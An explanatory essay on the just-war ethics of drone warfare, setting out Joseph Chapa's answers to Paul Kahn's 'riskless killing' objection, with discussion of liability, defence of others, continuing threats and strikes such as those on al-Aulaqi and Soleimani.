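# Joseph Chapa on risk asymmetry and the "riskless killing" objection to drone warfare

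## What is the "riskless killing" objection, and how did Joseph Chapa come to answer it?

In the ethics of war, the riskless killing objection holds that killing an enemy who cannot strike back is unjust, dishonourable, or both. Critics today usually direct it at remotely piloted aircraft (RPAs), or drones, such as the Predator and the Reaper, which crews fly from the ground, often from another continent. The crew can kill people who have no way to harm them in return. Some philosophers think this risk asymmetry removes the moral permission to kill that soldiers ordinarily have in war.

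Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer who flew the Predator and later earned a doctorate in philosophy at Oxford, has written about the ethics of drones since 2013. Understanding his answers requires knowing why anyone thought a soldier's permission to kill depended on the soldier's being in danger. The idea is not obvious, since nobody thinks a police marksman must give a hostage-taker a fair chance to fight back.

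### Why soldiers may kill each other

Just war theory, the tradition about when war is morally permissible, has two sets of rules. The first, *jus ad bellum*, governs the decision to go to war. A state needs a just cause, such as defence against aggression, and the good it hopes to do must be worth the destruction. The second, *jus in bello*, governs the fighting. In *Just War Theory*, Seth Lazar (2017) gives it three principles: soldiers may not intentionally attack noncombatants, any unintended harm to noncombatants must be proportionate to the goal of the attack, and soldiers must choose the least harmful means they feasibly can. On the traditional view, a soldier who follows these principles does no wrong, even if his government was wrong to go to war.

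The best-known argument for that last claim comes from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). As Lazar reconstructs it, Walzer starts from the premises that everyone has a right to life and that a legitimate act of war must not violate the rights of the people it is aimed at. If killing soldiers can be legitimate, they must have lost that right. Walzer says they lose it by threatening the lives of others, and by joining an armed force, since a recruit has "allowed himself to be made into a dangerous man". Philosophers call a person who has lost the right not to be killed *liable* to be killed. Civilians keep their rights because they threaten nobody. Soldiers on both sides are liable because they are all dangerous, whichever side has justice on its side, and this view is called the moral equality of combatants.

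The argument bases liability to be killed entirely on the danger a person poses, and many philosophers now think danger is not enough. Lazar mentions the Kurdish fighters who went to rescue Yazidis from the Islamic State. They certainly threatened the militants' lives, but it is hard to believe that they thereby lost their right to live. Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing in War* (2004), argues that the tenets of the traditional theory cannot be correct. Critics of this kind hold that people become liable by being responsible for a *wrongful* threat, so soldiers with a just cause are not liable at all. In his doctoral thesis, *The Limits of Liability in War*, Chapa sides with these critics against Walzer. He also points out that the equality thesis is more recent than it sounds. The sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria excused ordinary soldiers who fought in a doubtful war,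 but forbade them to fight in one they thought plainly unjust.

### Kahn's paradox

The legal scholar Paul Kahn, in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), took the traditional picture and asked what becomes of it when one side is safe. Kahn was writing about American military policy in general, three years after the air campaign over Kosovo, and the argument covers high-altitude bombing as much as drones. Robert Mark Simpson (2015), in *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry*, lays out its later steps, and Sebastian Kaempf, in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, gives a full statement of the premises:

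1. Killing is ordinarily murder, so killing in war needs some special ground.
2. That ground cannot be the enemy's guilt. Soldiers fight because their governments order them to, and they do not answer for the decision to go to war.
3. What remains is mutual danger. Each soldier threatens the other, so each one kills in self-defence.
4. A powerful state naturally tries to protect its own soldiers, and with good enough technology it succeeds.
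5. To the extent that it succeeds, its soldiers are no longer defending themselves against anything, and they lose their licence to kill.

The paradox is that a state has good reason to keep its soldiers safe, but keeping them safe removes the justification for the killing it sends them to do.

Without mutual risk, in the words of the abstract of Kahn's essay, "warfare must become policing", with different rules of engagement and different institutions to control the decision to use force. Kahn therefore does not conclude that the safe side must put up with aggression. An army may attack any enemy combatant, even one who is asleep. Police may use force only against people they reasonably suspect of wrongdoing, their aim is to arrest and try them, and they may kill only to stop an imminent threat to someone's life. A pilot at war may bomb an outpost full of idle soldiers, but the police, as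 Simpson says, may not bomb a building even if they know that everyone inside is planning a killing spree.

Weapons have put distance between killer and killed since the bow, and Kaempf concedes that perfectly symmetrical wars probably exist only in theory. He argues that the rules assume *relative* symmetry between the two sides across a whole war, not in every encounter, and that the United States has moved beyond it. No American died in combat over Kosovo. In Afghanistan, 40 American soldiers died between October 2001 and the end of March 2002, eight of them in combat-related incidents. In Iraq, 139 died between the invasion of March 2003 and President Bush's "Mission Accomplished" speech that May, 31 of them in combat-related incidents. But by August 2012, 1,961 Americans had died in the Afghan war and 4,422 in the Iraq war. Kaempf calls these totals low for wars of such length, and by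 historical standards they are, but they are still a great many deaths for an argument about the removal of risk. He needs to explain how much danger is enough for relative symmetry, which casualty figures alone cannot show.

Simpson has sympathy for Kahn but doubts that a state whose people face no danger must switch from war to policing. One objection is that Kahn's view gives the role of police to the stronger side, even if that side is the aggressor and has no right to use force. Another is that policing would put the stronger side's people in danger. Suppose an unjust aggressor's troops are camped near the border of a much stronger state. If that state is confined to police methods, it must either wait for the attack or send people in to make arrests, and both put its people at risk. They had been safe only because the state was fighting from a distance, so switching to policing removes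 the safety that was supposed to require the switch. Simpson also expects more deaths overall, because a weaker side that believes it is at war will resist arrest.

Simpson thinks the objection still matters for McMahan's followers, even though they have given up the idea that mutual danger licenses killing. Even a soldier who fights in self-defence against an unjust aggressor may kill only if the aggressor poses a serious enough threat to him, so as technology reduces the threat, it also narrows the permission to kill. This reasoning applies when the soldier is defending himself, but Chapa's main reply on the question of justice is that drone crews are usually defending somebody else.

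### Injustice, dishonour and ease

Kahn's argument is about justice, specifically that a strike wrongs the person it targets if the licence to kill has lapsed. But people who dislike riskless killing often object for other reasons, which a good reply to Kahn may not address.

The charge of dishonour is about the killer, so it could be true even if the person killed had no right to complain. Peter Olsthoorn (2022) collects several expressions of it in *Killing from a Safe Distance*. A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the essayist Susan Sontag wrote that "cowardly" was a better word for those who kill from beyond the range of retaliation than for the hijackers. Journalists have reported that people in the parts of Pakistan where drones killed Taliban leaders also thought the strikes cowardly. Soldiers sometimes feel something similar about easy targets. The poet Robert Graves, serving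 in the First World War, declined to shoot a German who was taking a bath, although the laws of war would have allowed it. Colonel M. Shane Riza has made the charge from within the Air Force, and Chapa answered him in a co-written article.

A different worry is that safety makes force too easy to use. Here the fault lies with governments, and the rules at stake are mostly those on going to war. Sarah Kreps and John Kaag have argued this way, and so has Walzer, in an essay for *Ethics, Technology & War* (2016), an issue of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' journal. Walzer adds that low risk tempts officials to relax the rules about whom they may target, and argues that the Obama administration did so without public debate. The philosopher Jai Galliott, whose view Simpson summarises, appeals to the rule that war must be a last resort: a state with an enormous technological advantage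 can nearly always find some way to redress a wrong short of full-scale combat. (Better weapons do not obviously give a state better alternatives to fighting, so a good deal hangs on "full-scale".)

Defenders of drones compare a drone strike with a strike by a crewed aircraft, which might well kill more bystanders. Olsthoorn replies that governments also use drones where they would not have sent a crewed aircraft, and that in those cases a drone strike kills more civilians than doing nothing would. That seems right, but whether it is bad to make force easier to use depends on which wars states fight as a result. Simpson cites Beauchamp and Savulescu, who see it as an advantage of drones that states would be more willing to stop atrocities abroad if their own people were not at risk.

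### Strawser's duty and the missing pilot

In "Moral Predators" (2010), the best-known defence of drones, the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that commanders are obliged to seek the very safety that critics object to. He relies on the principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn quotes in full. If a commander orders someone to achieve a good goal, then other things being equal the commander must not expose that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means could not. The means must also be just and must not make the world worse. A commander who marched a platoon through a minefield when a clear road led to the same hill would violate the principle. Because drones spare aircrews a lethal risk, commanders have a duty to use a drone where it can do the job as well and as justly as a crewed aircraft. Strawser places the drone in a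 long history of "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe", a line that appears in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014).

This has some force as a reply to the charge of dishonour, since it is odd to demand that people risk death for the sake of appearances. It is a weaker reply to Kahn than it seems. Strawser's principle protects someone engaged in a justified act, and Kahn disputes whether the act is justified. One could accept the principle and still believe that it does not cover killing without risk to the killer. An answer to Kahn has to explain what justifies the killing when self-defence does not.

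Chapa had a different complaint about Strawser, which he applied to ethicists generally in *Drones, Ethics, and The Indispensable Pilot* (2014), an essay for the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC). He wrote that they tend to consider everyone inside the combat zone, from civilians to tribal leaders, as well as Washington, but miss the person flying the aircraft. He found this omission on both sides of the debate. Strawser's case rests on the crews' being far from the main fighting, which Chapa granted was technically true but thought misleading. Kahn calls remote war riskless, and Kreps and Kaag worry about a war without risk, as though no people were fighting it. Chapa replied that troops on the ground, the minds of the crews and the bases at home are all at risk.

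The complaint is a little unfair to Strawser, whose argument is about keeping pilots alive. It also doesn't undermine the duty he proposed, because if drone crews do face hidden dangers, commanders ought to reduce those too. But it does cast doubt on the description "riskless", which Strawser needs nearly as much as Kahn does.

### Chapa's career and writings

When he wrote that essay, Chapa was finishing a master's degree in philosophy at Boston College. He had served as a pilot and instructor pilot in Oklahoma, Nevada and Missouri, and had deployed twice, to Afghanistan and Europe. The US Air Force Academy later paid for his Oxford doctorate so that he would return to teach in its philosophy department. He finished the thesis during the COVID-19 pandemic, then became the first Chief Responsible AI Ethics Officer of the Department of the Air Force. He later joined the faculty of the Marine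 Command and Staff College, according to Providence's *Joseph O. Chapa*.

Most of the dates below come from a list in Air University Press's *Lt Col Joseph O. Chapa*. Two of the entries are not specifically about drones. The article in *Social Theory and Practice* is about whether the martial virtues amount to a role morality for soldiers, as its title indicates. A role morality is a set of standards that bind people because of their job. In the 2019 essay *Moral Philosophy as a Force Protection Measure*, Chapa describes the balance a soldier must keep between respecting an enemy's life and taking it.

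| Date | Work | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2013 | "The Ethics of Remotely Piloted Aircraft" (in Spanish) | *Air and Space Power Journal*, Spanish edition |
| 2014 | "Drones, Ethics, and The Indispensable Pilot" | CIMSEC |
| September–October 2014 | "Remotely Piloted Aircraft and War in the Public Relations Domain" | *Air and Space Power Journal* |
| November 2016 | "The Just Warrior Ethos: A Response to Colonel Riza" (with Dave Blair) | *Journal of Military Ethics* |
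| March 2018 | "Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Risk, and Killing as Sacrifice" | *Journal of Military Ethics* |
| April 2018 | "The Martial Virtues: A Role Morality for Soldiers?" | *Social Theory and Practice* |
| December 2018 | "The Ethics of Remote Weapons: Reapers, Red Herrings, and a Real Problem" | *One Nation Under Drones* (Naval Institute Press) |
| 2019 | "Moral Philosophy as a Force Protection Measure" | The Strategy Bridge |
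| February 2021 | "Human Judgment in Remote Warfare" | *Conceptualising Remote Warfare* (E-IR) |
| July 2022 | *Is Remote Warfare Moral?* | PublicAffairs |

The thesis is about killing in war generally, and its four main papers deal with who is liable to be killed and what is still lost when a killing is justified. The 2022 book is for a wider audience and draws on Chapa's own experience of flying. According to political scientist Christine Sixta Rinehart's review, *#Reviewing Is Remote Warfare Moral* (The Strategy Bridge, 2023), the second chapter covers "riskless warfare" and the warrior ethos, the fourth covers the justification of killing, and the sixth covers the charge of cowardice.

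## Can killing be just when only one side is in danger?

Kahn's paradox depends on the idea that soldiers at war kill in self-defence. Chapa does not discuss Kahn in his thesis, but he rejects this idea. He argues in the third chapter that soldiers with a just cause kill mainly to defend other people, even when they are in danger themselves. If he is right, it matters much less whether the danger is mutual.

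### The gunship

His first case is an ambush in Afghanistan in November 2016. Enemy fighters fired on a Special Forces team of American and Afghan soldiers from several positions with small arms, heavy machine guns and grenades, and the team suffered 16 casualties within minutes. Its air controller called on an AC-130U gunship circling above, a large aircraft armed with cannon. The crew of 14 made 19 strikes, some with howitzer rounds, close to friendly troops. The US Air Force estimates that they saved 50 lives.

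The crew faced no plausible threat, since they were flying at night, at 7,000 to 10,000 feet, over an enemy with very little that could reach them. Chapa assumes that the American war in Afghanistan was just, that the strikes hit only combatants and that nothing less would have stopped the attack. He concludes that if the crew were justified, it must be because they were defending the team.

Chapa thinks such cases are common. Artillery, snipers and cruise missiles all let soldiers kill from beyond the enemy's reach, and even an infantryman giving covering fire shoots from relative safety to protect a comrade in the open. Chapa does not list drones here, but his argument about gunships also applies to them, since a Reaper crew in Nevada who fired on the same ambush would have been defending the same team. He later raised the question for drones himself in his 2022 book, *Is Remote Warfare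 Moral?* The bookseller Past Forward's description of the book includes the question of whether risk or the defence of others justifies military violence.

Kahn could accept all of this, though, because even the rules of policing would have allowed a marksman in the gunship to fire when the team below was in imminent danger. The case refutes the claim that killing is just only if the killer is at risk. But to justify bombing the outpost of idle soldiers, Chapa has to extend the defence of others beyond the people under fire at that moment.

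### Why the killing is a duty

Theorists usually ask whether soldiers are permitted to kill, but Chapa thinks the gunship crew were obliged to. He calls such killings "duty killings". In his simplest example, Agatha is trying to murder Violet, who cannot defend herself. Theresa can save Violet without harm or risk to herself, but only by killing Agatha. Chapa holds that Theresa would be wrong to stand by.

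Many people will agree that Theresa may kill Agatha but hesitate to say that she must. Chapa relies here on the philosopher Cécile Fabre, one of his supervisors, who argues for this duty in steps. Someone with food to spare must give some to a starving person. Someone with a gun must lend it to a victim who needs it to fight off a murderer. When the victim can survive only if the gun's owner fires it, the owner must fire. The last step is the contestable one, partly because killing can do lasting psychological damage to the killer. Fabre counts that damage as part of the burden of the rescue, and an ordinary rescuer has no duty to act when the burden is heavy.

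Soldiers are less free to refuse to help. They have sworn an oath and accepted pay to defend one another, and Chapa thinks this obliges them to take very great risks. The gunship crew would have had to help even if the enemy had a real chance of shooting them down.

On this account, safety has the opposite effect from the one Kahn claims. For an ordinary rescuer like Theresa, it helps turn the permission to kill into a duty, because she has that duty only when she can carry out the rescue without much sacrifice.

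### The marines who could have stayed on their ships

A firefight between two armies looks much more like self-defence. Chapa gives the example of Sergeant William Harrell, a US marine who was defending his company's command post on Iwo Jima in March 1945. When a Japanese soldier set an armed grenade next to his head, Harrell had to kill or be killed. He shoved the grenade back, and the explosion killed the soldier and blew off Harrell's right hand.

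But Harrell was in that foxhole because his division had landed on the island. On the morning of 19 February, three divisions of marines were waiting offshore. They were safe from the island's defenders as long as they stayed there, and they knew that if they landed they would have to kill to survive. Self-defence, too, must use the least harmful means that will work. Chapa borrows an example from the philosopher Helen Frowe, in which a gunman corners a woman with a gun and a parachute at the edge of a cliff. Most theorists think she should jump rather than shoot him. If self-defence were the only thing at stake, the marines likewise should have stayed on their boats. Nearly 6,000 of them died in the battle, along with an estimated 18,000 Japanese soldiers.

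The answer changes when a third party is in danger. Suppose the woman on the cliff is standing between the gunman and her daughter. She can still save herself by jumping, but then her daughter will die, so she has a duty to stay and fight. Chapa thinks the marines were like the mother, because by going to war they had drawn onto themselves a threat that would otherwise have fallen on people in Hawaii or California. Once Harrell was under attack, he had a right of self-defence in addition to the duty that had put him there.

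One objection is that the marines had no real choice, since their government would have imprisoned them for refusing to land. Chapa sets this aside because he is asking what justified killing the Japanese soldier, and the threat of punishment from the marines' own side is irrelevant to that. A harder question is how directly the battle defended people at home. Japan had lost most of its fleet by February 1945 and was in no state to attack California, so the justification has to come from the war as a whole.

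That makes the Iwo Jima case more useful against Kahn than the gunship case. Danger on the island was about as mutual as it has ever been, and Chapa gives a reason to think that it still wasn't what justified the killing. He also extends the defence of others from a single firefight to a campaign. However, Kahn wanted a justification that soldiers on both sides could use, and only the side with a just cause can appeal to the defence of others.

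### Luck and the mistaken defender

Even a soldier with a duty to defend others needs to know which of the enemy are liable to be killed. Chapa starts from McMahan's answer, the "responsibility account". As Chapa describes it, a person becomes liable if he voluntarily does something that foreseeably puts others at risk and a wrongful threat results, even if he is not to blame for it. In McMahan's example, a careful driver's well-maintained car goes out of control in freak circumstances and heads for a pedestrian. The driver chose to drive knowing that it carries a small risk, so the pedestrian may blow up the car to save herself. A man who presses "send" on a phone that a villain has secretly wired to a bomb is not liable, because he could not have foreseen any risk.

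Both men are unlucky. To explain why only the driver is liable, Chapa uses a distinction from Ronald Dworkin's theory of distributive justice. Option luck is the outcome of a gamble someone chose to take, as when an investor loses her savings on the stock market. Brute luck is bad luck that does not come from a gamble, as when a thief takes the savings. Michael Otsuka had already applied the distinction to self-defence, arguing that a person who tries to shoot someone who turns out to be innocent has gambled and lost.

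Chapa's own contribution concerns people who are morally required to take a risk. Suppose the driver is taking an ambulance to a patient who will die without her, and the same freak accident happens. McMahan thinks she is justified in driving but still liable to be killed if she threatens a pedestrian. Chapa disagrees because she had a duty to drive, so the risk was not morally optional even though she drove voluntarily. He therefore counts her bad luck as brute luck, like that of the man with the phone, and thinks she keeps her right not to be killed.

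In the next case, the identical twin of an escaped murderer has his car break down at night and knocks at a house for help. The resident, who has heard from the authorities that the murderer attacks anyone he meets, mistakes the twin for him and lunges with a knife. If the resident is alone, Chapa agrees with McMahan that he is liable, because defending oneself is optional. But if his children are inside, he reasonably believes that he *must* attack, and Chapa thinks he is not liable.

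Chapa generalises this as the Principle of Justified Belief in Moral Obligations: nobody becomes liable to defensive harm by doing what he is epistemically justified in thinking morality demands of him. "Epistemically justified" means that his evidence supports the belief. On page 89 of the thesis, Chapa describes such a person as the victim of bad "option" luck. This must be a slip for "brute", because he has just said that bad option luck does not prevent liability.

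Chapa argues that the ambulance driver and the father each had a duty relative to their evidence, but that neither had one in light of all the facts. This is his reply to the objection that the driver really had a duty and the father only thought he had one. If the driver had known that she would run down one innocent person on the way to saving another, it would have been wrong for her to set out. Chapa also limits the principle to mistakes about the facts. It does not protect someone who believes that morality requires genocide, because he thinks no one can be justified in believing that.

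The principle has odd results. If two residents acted on the same evidence about the same visitor, only the one without children would be liable. The visitor has done nothing wrong in either case and may not know whether there are children in the house. If the father is not liable, the visitor wrongs him by killing him to survive. When discussing the man with the phone, Chapa allows that a victim might have special reasons to put her own life first, but he does not develop the idea.

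### Three views of the soldiers on the wrong side

The principle applies to any soldier who reasonably but mistakenly believes he is defending his country against aggression. Chapa infers that soldiers on the two sides can sometimes be moral equals because neither is liable, whereas Walzer thinks they are equals because both are.

| | Soldier with a just cause | Soldier on the unjust side who should know better | Soldier on the unjust side who reasonably believes he is defending others |
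|---|---|---|---|
| Walzer | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| McMahan | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
| Chapa | Not liable | Liable | Not liable |

Chapa cites Field Marshal Rommel as a soldier who should have known better, since he was senior enough to see that Germany's war was not defensive. A German conscript might have had good reason to think the war was defensive, and Chapa holds that to that extent the conscript was not liable.

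Chapa rejects Walzer's view partly because of two other cases. In an episode from the Vietnam War, an American patrol fired on men unloading boats and found at daybreak that they had killed fishermen. Suppose their colonel had known the truth and lied to them. The patrol may not be to blame, but the fishermen were certainly wronged. Now suppose that the 2003 invasion of Iraq was unjust, and that an American bomber crew killed twenty Iraqi soldiers in its opening moments. On Walzer's view, the crew did these soldiers no wrong. Chapa asks why a president's order should be able to remove the right to life of about half a million Iraqi soldiers when a colonel's order cannot remove a fisherman's. Walzer's defenders can reply that the Iraqis had joined an army, but Swiss soldiers had too, and nobody thinks the crew could justly have killed them. Chapa treats this as a consequence Walzer's followers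 must accept rather than as a refutation.

Traditional theorists start from something like Chapa's observation. *Just War Theory & the Conduct of Asymmetric Warfare* explains the equality of soldiers by the fact that they fight largely out of loyalty and accept what their side tells them about its cause. Chapa also requires that the evidence support their belief. McMahan thinks well-founded mistakes about the cause are rare in war. Chapa suspects that they do happen, but says their frequency is outside the scope of his argument.

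The disagreement with McMahan affects how many deaths a just war has to justify. Suppose a strike saves fifty people but kills ten enemy soldiers who sincerely and reasonably, but wrongly, believe they are defending their country. (These numbers are illustrative and not Chapa's.) Wide proportionality compares the good achieved with the harm to people who are not liable to it. McMahan considers the ten soldiers liable, so their deaths don't count in this comparison. Chapa counts them just as he would count civilians. On his view, the strike may still be justified as the lesser evil, but it kills ten innocent people, and it would be very hard to defend if it saved only twelve. If five bystanders also die, McMahan weighs five deaths against the fifty lives saved, while Chapa weighs fifteen.

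Chapa draws this conclusion about the decision to go to war, which he thinks becomes harder to justify. Applying it to a single strike extends his argument and raises a difficulty. He compares killing these soldiers with killing bystanders as a side effect, but the strike is aimed at the ten. Most people think killing innocent people on purpose is much harder to justify than killing them as a side effect, so counting the ten like civilians may still give their deaths too little weight. Chapa calls their deaths a moral tragedy, but he does not say why a crew is permitted to kill them intentionally.

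### What a drone crew would have to show

In Kahn's traditional picture, mutual danger makes every enemy soldier a legitimate target. Anyone who gives up this picture has to show instead that each person a strike kills is liable to be killed, or that the strike is justified even though that person is not liable.

Chapa's second chapter uses the no-fly zones over Iraq in the 1990s to make a general argument about liability. Until 1998, an American pilot who came under fire from a mobile missile launcher could shoot back only at that launcher, which had often driven off and hidden. New rules then let pilots strike almost any part of the Iraqi air defences in the zones, including fixed sites whose operators had not fired. Attacks on American aircraft became less frequent. Chapa thinks these strikes were justified, but not simply because they worked. Bombing a house might also have deterred Saddam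 Hussein, but the person inside would not have been liable.

The difference, he argues, is that the missile operator was signalling a threat. Imagine that two men have come to kill someone in a room with two doors. One blocks the first door with a loaded gun, and the other blocks the second with an unloaded gun. The second man cannot shoot anybody, but he takes part in the attack by cutting off the escape. Armies do the same on a larger scale. In 1862 Confederate soldiers at Manassas Junction painted tree trunks to look like cannon, which helped delay a Union advance while the Confederate army withdrew. Chapa (2021), in *Just War Traditions and Revisions*, extends the point to anyone who puts on a uniform and fills a post, because she adds to the threat "even if she never fires a shot". Medics and chaplains who wear their symbols signal that they are not a threat, so they are not liable.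 Signalling counts towards liability only if it contributes to a real and unjust threat.

If this argument works, it covers the idle soldiers in Kahn's outpost. (Chapa has a separate argument about the continuing harm that an occupying army does.) But the step from the painted logs to the ordinary soldier is large. The logs delayed the Union army, while a clerk in uniform far from the front may make no difference to the enemy's plans. It is not obvious that he could lose his right to life for so small a contribution.

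The argument also fits drone warfare less well than one might expect, because irregular fighters may have neither a uniform nor a recognisable post. A fighter who dresses as a civilian is signalling that he is not taking part. He may still be liable for what he does, but someone has to find out what that is. Chapa discusses Anwar al-Aulaqi, the American-born preacher whom the United States killed in a drone strike in Yemen in 2011, and judges from the available evidence that he seems to have been planning lethal attacks on Americans. Kahn wanted police to make this sort of finding about a person's conduct before using force. On the question of whom a crew that is not in danger may kill, Chapa and Kahn are therefore closer than their starting points suggest, although Chapa does not require an imminent threat or a trial.

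Chapa's own third chapter makes his account hard to apply to a regular army. Its argument about signalling implies that nearly every soldier on the unjust side is liable, but the Principle of Justified Belief in Moral Obligations then exempts those who reasonably believe that they are doing their duty. A drone crew can see a soldier's uniform but not what evidence he had about the justice of the war. In *Just War Theory*, Lazar complains that philosophers' examples usually presuppose omniscience, and the complaint has some force here. The law does not require crews to settle whether a soldier is exempt, though they and their commanders still face that moral question. Lazar reports that most critics of the traditional theory would leave the law alone because attempts to tighten it would undermine its authority.

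The drone crew's safety may matter morally when the enemy is reasonably mistaken. An infantryman under attack by such an enemy might claim a special permission to put his own life first, a kind of permission Chapa mentions but does not develop. A crew in Nevada cannot claim it because they are not in danger, so they would have to justify the killing entirely by the good it does for other people.

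## Is remote warfare really without risk, and what if a whole country is safe?

If drone crews kill to defend other people, it should not matter whether they are in danger themselves. Chapa also denied that remote warfare is riskless in his 2014 essay for CIMSEC, citing risks to troops, crews and bases.

Chapa wrote that nobody had yet fought a war with drones alone, and that the enemy can still kill the soldiers a drone supports. Drone crews also risk psychological harm. Chapa knew of only a few documented cases of post-traumatic stress disorder among them and called the danger "present but indeterminate", but he expected it to grow. A pilot in the United States who attacks a target in Pakistan is already about as far away as anyone on Earth can be. Better technology can't add to that distance, but it can sharpen the picture enough for the pilot to see fear on a man's face.

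Neither point weakens Kahn's argument much, because it depends on whether the enemy endangers the killer himself. A threat to the troops is a threat to people other than the drone operator. The operator may also suffer psychologically from killing, but that doesn't make the killing self-defence, just as a hangman's nightmares don't make an execution self-defence.

Chapa's point about bases is more relevant, because the enemy might kill the crew there. A government that fights from home turns its home bases into military targets. If an enemy state kills an F-15E pilot while she sleeps on a base in Afghanistan, the others who die will mostly be military too. If it kills a drone pilot asleep in her house near an American base, her husband and children may die with her. Chapa thinks the attack could still be legal, if her military value outweighed their deaths. (The attacker would also have to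 consider whether it could strike her at work instead.) He limits the legal point to enemy states, since any attack by a terrorist group is illegal, but such a group might want to attack the base just as much.

The danger of retaliation at home is a good reason to stop calling drone warfare riskless, but it is also an argument against fighting that way. The philosopher Harry van der Linden makes this one of his objections in *Arguments against Drone Warfare* (2016). The crews at Creech Air Force Base, outside Las Vegas, blend into the civilian population before and after work, much like the militants they hunt. People who want revenge may also attack civilians instead of the crews. Faisal Shahzad, who planned to set off a car bomb in Times Square in 2010, cited drone strikes in Pakistan as his justification. Van der Linden grants that governments could reduce the danger to civilians by moving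 the control stations away from cities or closer to the fighting.

### Attacks on air bases since 2025

Chapa expected critics to say that al-Qaeda could not reach a base in Nevada. He replied that nobody knew what the next enemy would be able to do, and events have since supported him. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. Rothman (2026) writes in *How Vulnerable Is America to an 'Operation Spiderweb' at Home?* that Ukrainian operators had spent 18 months smuggling cheap drones into Russia in cabins that looked like shipping containers.

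American bases have proved vulnerable too. Small Wars Journal's *FPV Drones and the Exposure of U.S. Airbases* (2026) describes footage of a small drone that circled over Victory Base in Iraq for nearly two minutes and chose a target without any visible response. Autonomy Global reports that an Iran-backed militia used such drones there in March 2026 to hit a medical evacuation helicopter and an air defence radar. Cantwell's *Defeating the Drones* (2026) explains that existing radars struggle to detect and track small drones. Small Wars Journal (2025) warned that the United States keeps nearly all its bombers at five domestic bases, and that cheap drones could cripple the fleet.

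These attacks and warnings concern aircraft and equipment. They make an attack on a drone base in Nevada easier to imagine, but they do not show that its pilots are in much danger today. In Ukraine, each army hunts the other's drone operators, who usually work close enough to the front for the enemy to reach them. That war is very different from the one Kahn's followers object to. In E-International Relations' *Human Judgment in Remote Warfare* (2021), Chapa cites a finding that by 2017 only the United States, Britain and China flew armed drones abroad from their own territory. The riskless killing objection therefore concerns a few powerful states and the weak enemies they have mostly fought.

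### Anwar al-Aulaqi and the "continuing threat"

The hardest case for Chapa is a strike far from any battlefield, with no friendly troops nearby to protect. He dealt with it in a footnote to the 2014 essay. He wrote that because Congress had authorised military force in 2001, everyone targeted had, from a legal perspective, posed an imminent threat to the United States. He concluded that even the strikes in Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan were self-defence, "and therefore involved risk".

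This is too quick, because the 2001 authorisation let the president use force against those responsible for the attacks of 11 September but did not establish that each person hit by a missile was about to attack anyone. Van der Linden argues that the right of self-defence in the UN Charter did not cover the campaign in Pakistan, and that most strikes there under President Obama hit suspected low-level militants with local aims. He cites a count from October 2014 that named only 703 of the 2,379 people killed and identified 84 of them as members of al-Qaeda. There may have been more members among the unnamed, but having so few names gives little assurance that the United States knew well whom it was killing.

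Chapa is more careful in the fourth chapter of his thesis, where he discusses Anwar al-Aulaqi. The Obama administration said that al-Aulaqi had directed the man who tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009, and that he posed a "continuing and imminent threat". It put him on its target list in April 2010 and killed him in September 2011. If "imminent" means about to happen, it is hard to see how a threat could stay imminent for a year and a half.

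Chapa thinks a threat need not be imminent to justify killing in defense. He considers two hikers crossing a desert with one water hole, who will both die unless they drink that evening. In the morning Agatha overtakes Violet, shows her a box of rat poison and says that she will get to the water first and poison what she leaves. Violet can't catch up, but she has a gun. The harm is hours away, but Violet can prevent it only by acting now, so Chapa thinks she may shoot. He suggests, without trying to establish it, that September 2011 may likewise have been the only time when the United States could kill al-Aulaqi without doing disproportionate harm to others.

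The chapter mainly proposes a further category, the *continuing threat*, in which an attacker is already violating someone's rights, will go on doing so, and can still be stopped. Suppose Agatha locks Violet in a comfortable building, and Violet can get out only by shooting Agatha. Most people would say that Violet may not kill to avoid an hour of captivity but may kill to avoid a lifetime of it. Severity matters as well as duration. If a villain prevents someone from ever hearing Beethoven again, that person probably may not kill the villain, even though the harm lasts for life.

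Chapa compares the total harm to the area under a curve. If m(t) is the severity of the harm at time t, and the captivity will end at time T, then killing Agatha at time s prevents harm equal to the integral of m(t) from s to T, which shrinks as s approaches T. Violet may therefore be justified in killing Agatha at the start of a long imprisonment but not on the day before it ends, which Chapa admits is counterintuitive.

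The account works well for armies of occupation. A soldier asleep in a country his side has unjustly invaded is helping to deny its people their political freedom, perhaps permanently, even though he isn't about to kill anyone. His victims may kill him for the same reason Violet may kill her jailer. This gives Chapa a second way to justify bombing an outpost of idle soldiers, provided they are unjust occupiers.

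It does not cover al-Aulaqi. He had not invaded anyone's territory, so Chapa concludes that he does not seem to have posed a continuing threat. He threatened lethal violence in the future. A follower of Walzer could call him a legitimate target simply as a member of al-Qaeda's forces, if the United States was fighting a just war against them. Chapa cannot make this argument because he judges people by what they individually do.

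Chapa adds that his account might cast doubt on the case for *any* war against an enemy that does not credibly threaten political autonomy, such as the American-led wars against transnational terrorist groups. He does not pursue the question, though the United States carried out its most controversial drone strikes in those wars. Under the thesis's argument, such a strike would have to meet a much stricter test than the one in the 2014 footnote, with evidence that the target was planning to kill people and that waiting would have lost the last good chance to stop him.

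Chapa returned to strikes of this kind in his 2022 book. Its publisher, Perseus Books, mentions his analysis of the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in Baghdad in January 2020. Cronshaw (2024), an Australian army chaplain who reviewed the book, reports the general test that killing a high-value target is justified only if the strike is discriminate, proportionate and necessary to defeat an unjust threat and defend innocent people elsewhere.

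Unlike al-Aulaqi, Soleimani had American troops within his reach. The Pentagon said he was planning attacks on them and on diplomats in the region. If that was true, the difficult condition to meet is necessity. Iran could replace a general, so killing Soleimani would have prevented the attacks only if they depended on him.

### Kreps and Kaag on the temptation to fight

Even if every strike met this test, drones might still make governments too willing to use force. Sarah Kreps and John Kaag argue that drones create a moral hazard, meaning that the people who make a decision do not bear its harmful consequences. In Chapa's summary, voters in democracies tend to turn against wars in which their own soldiers die. Drones remove that political pressure, so leaders may use force even when they have strong moral reasons not to. Leaders can also strike in a country like Yemen without sending in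 an army, so they don't have to defend a large war to the public.

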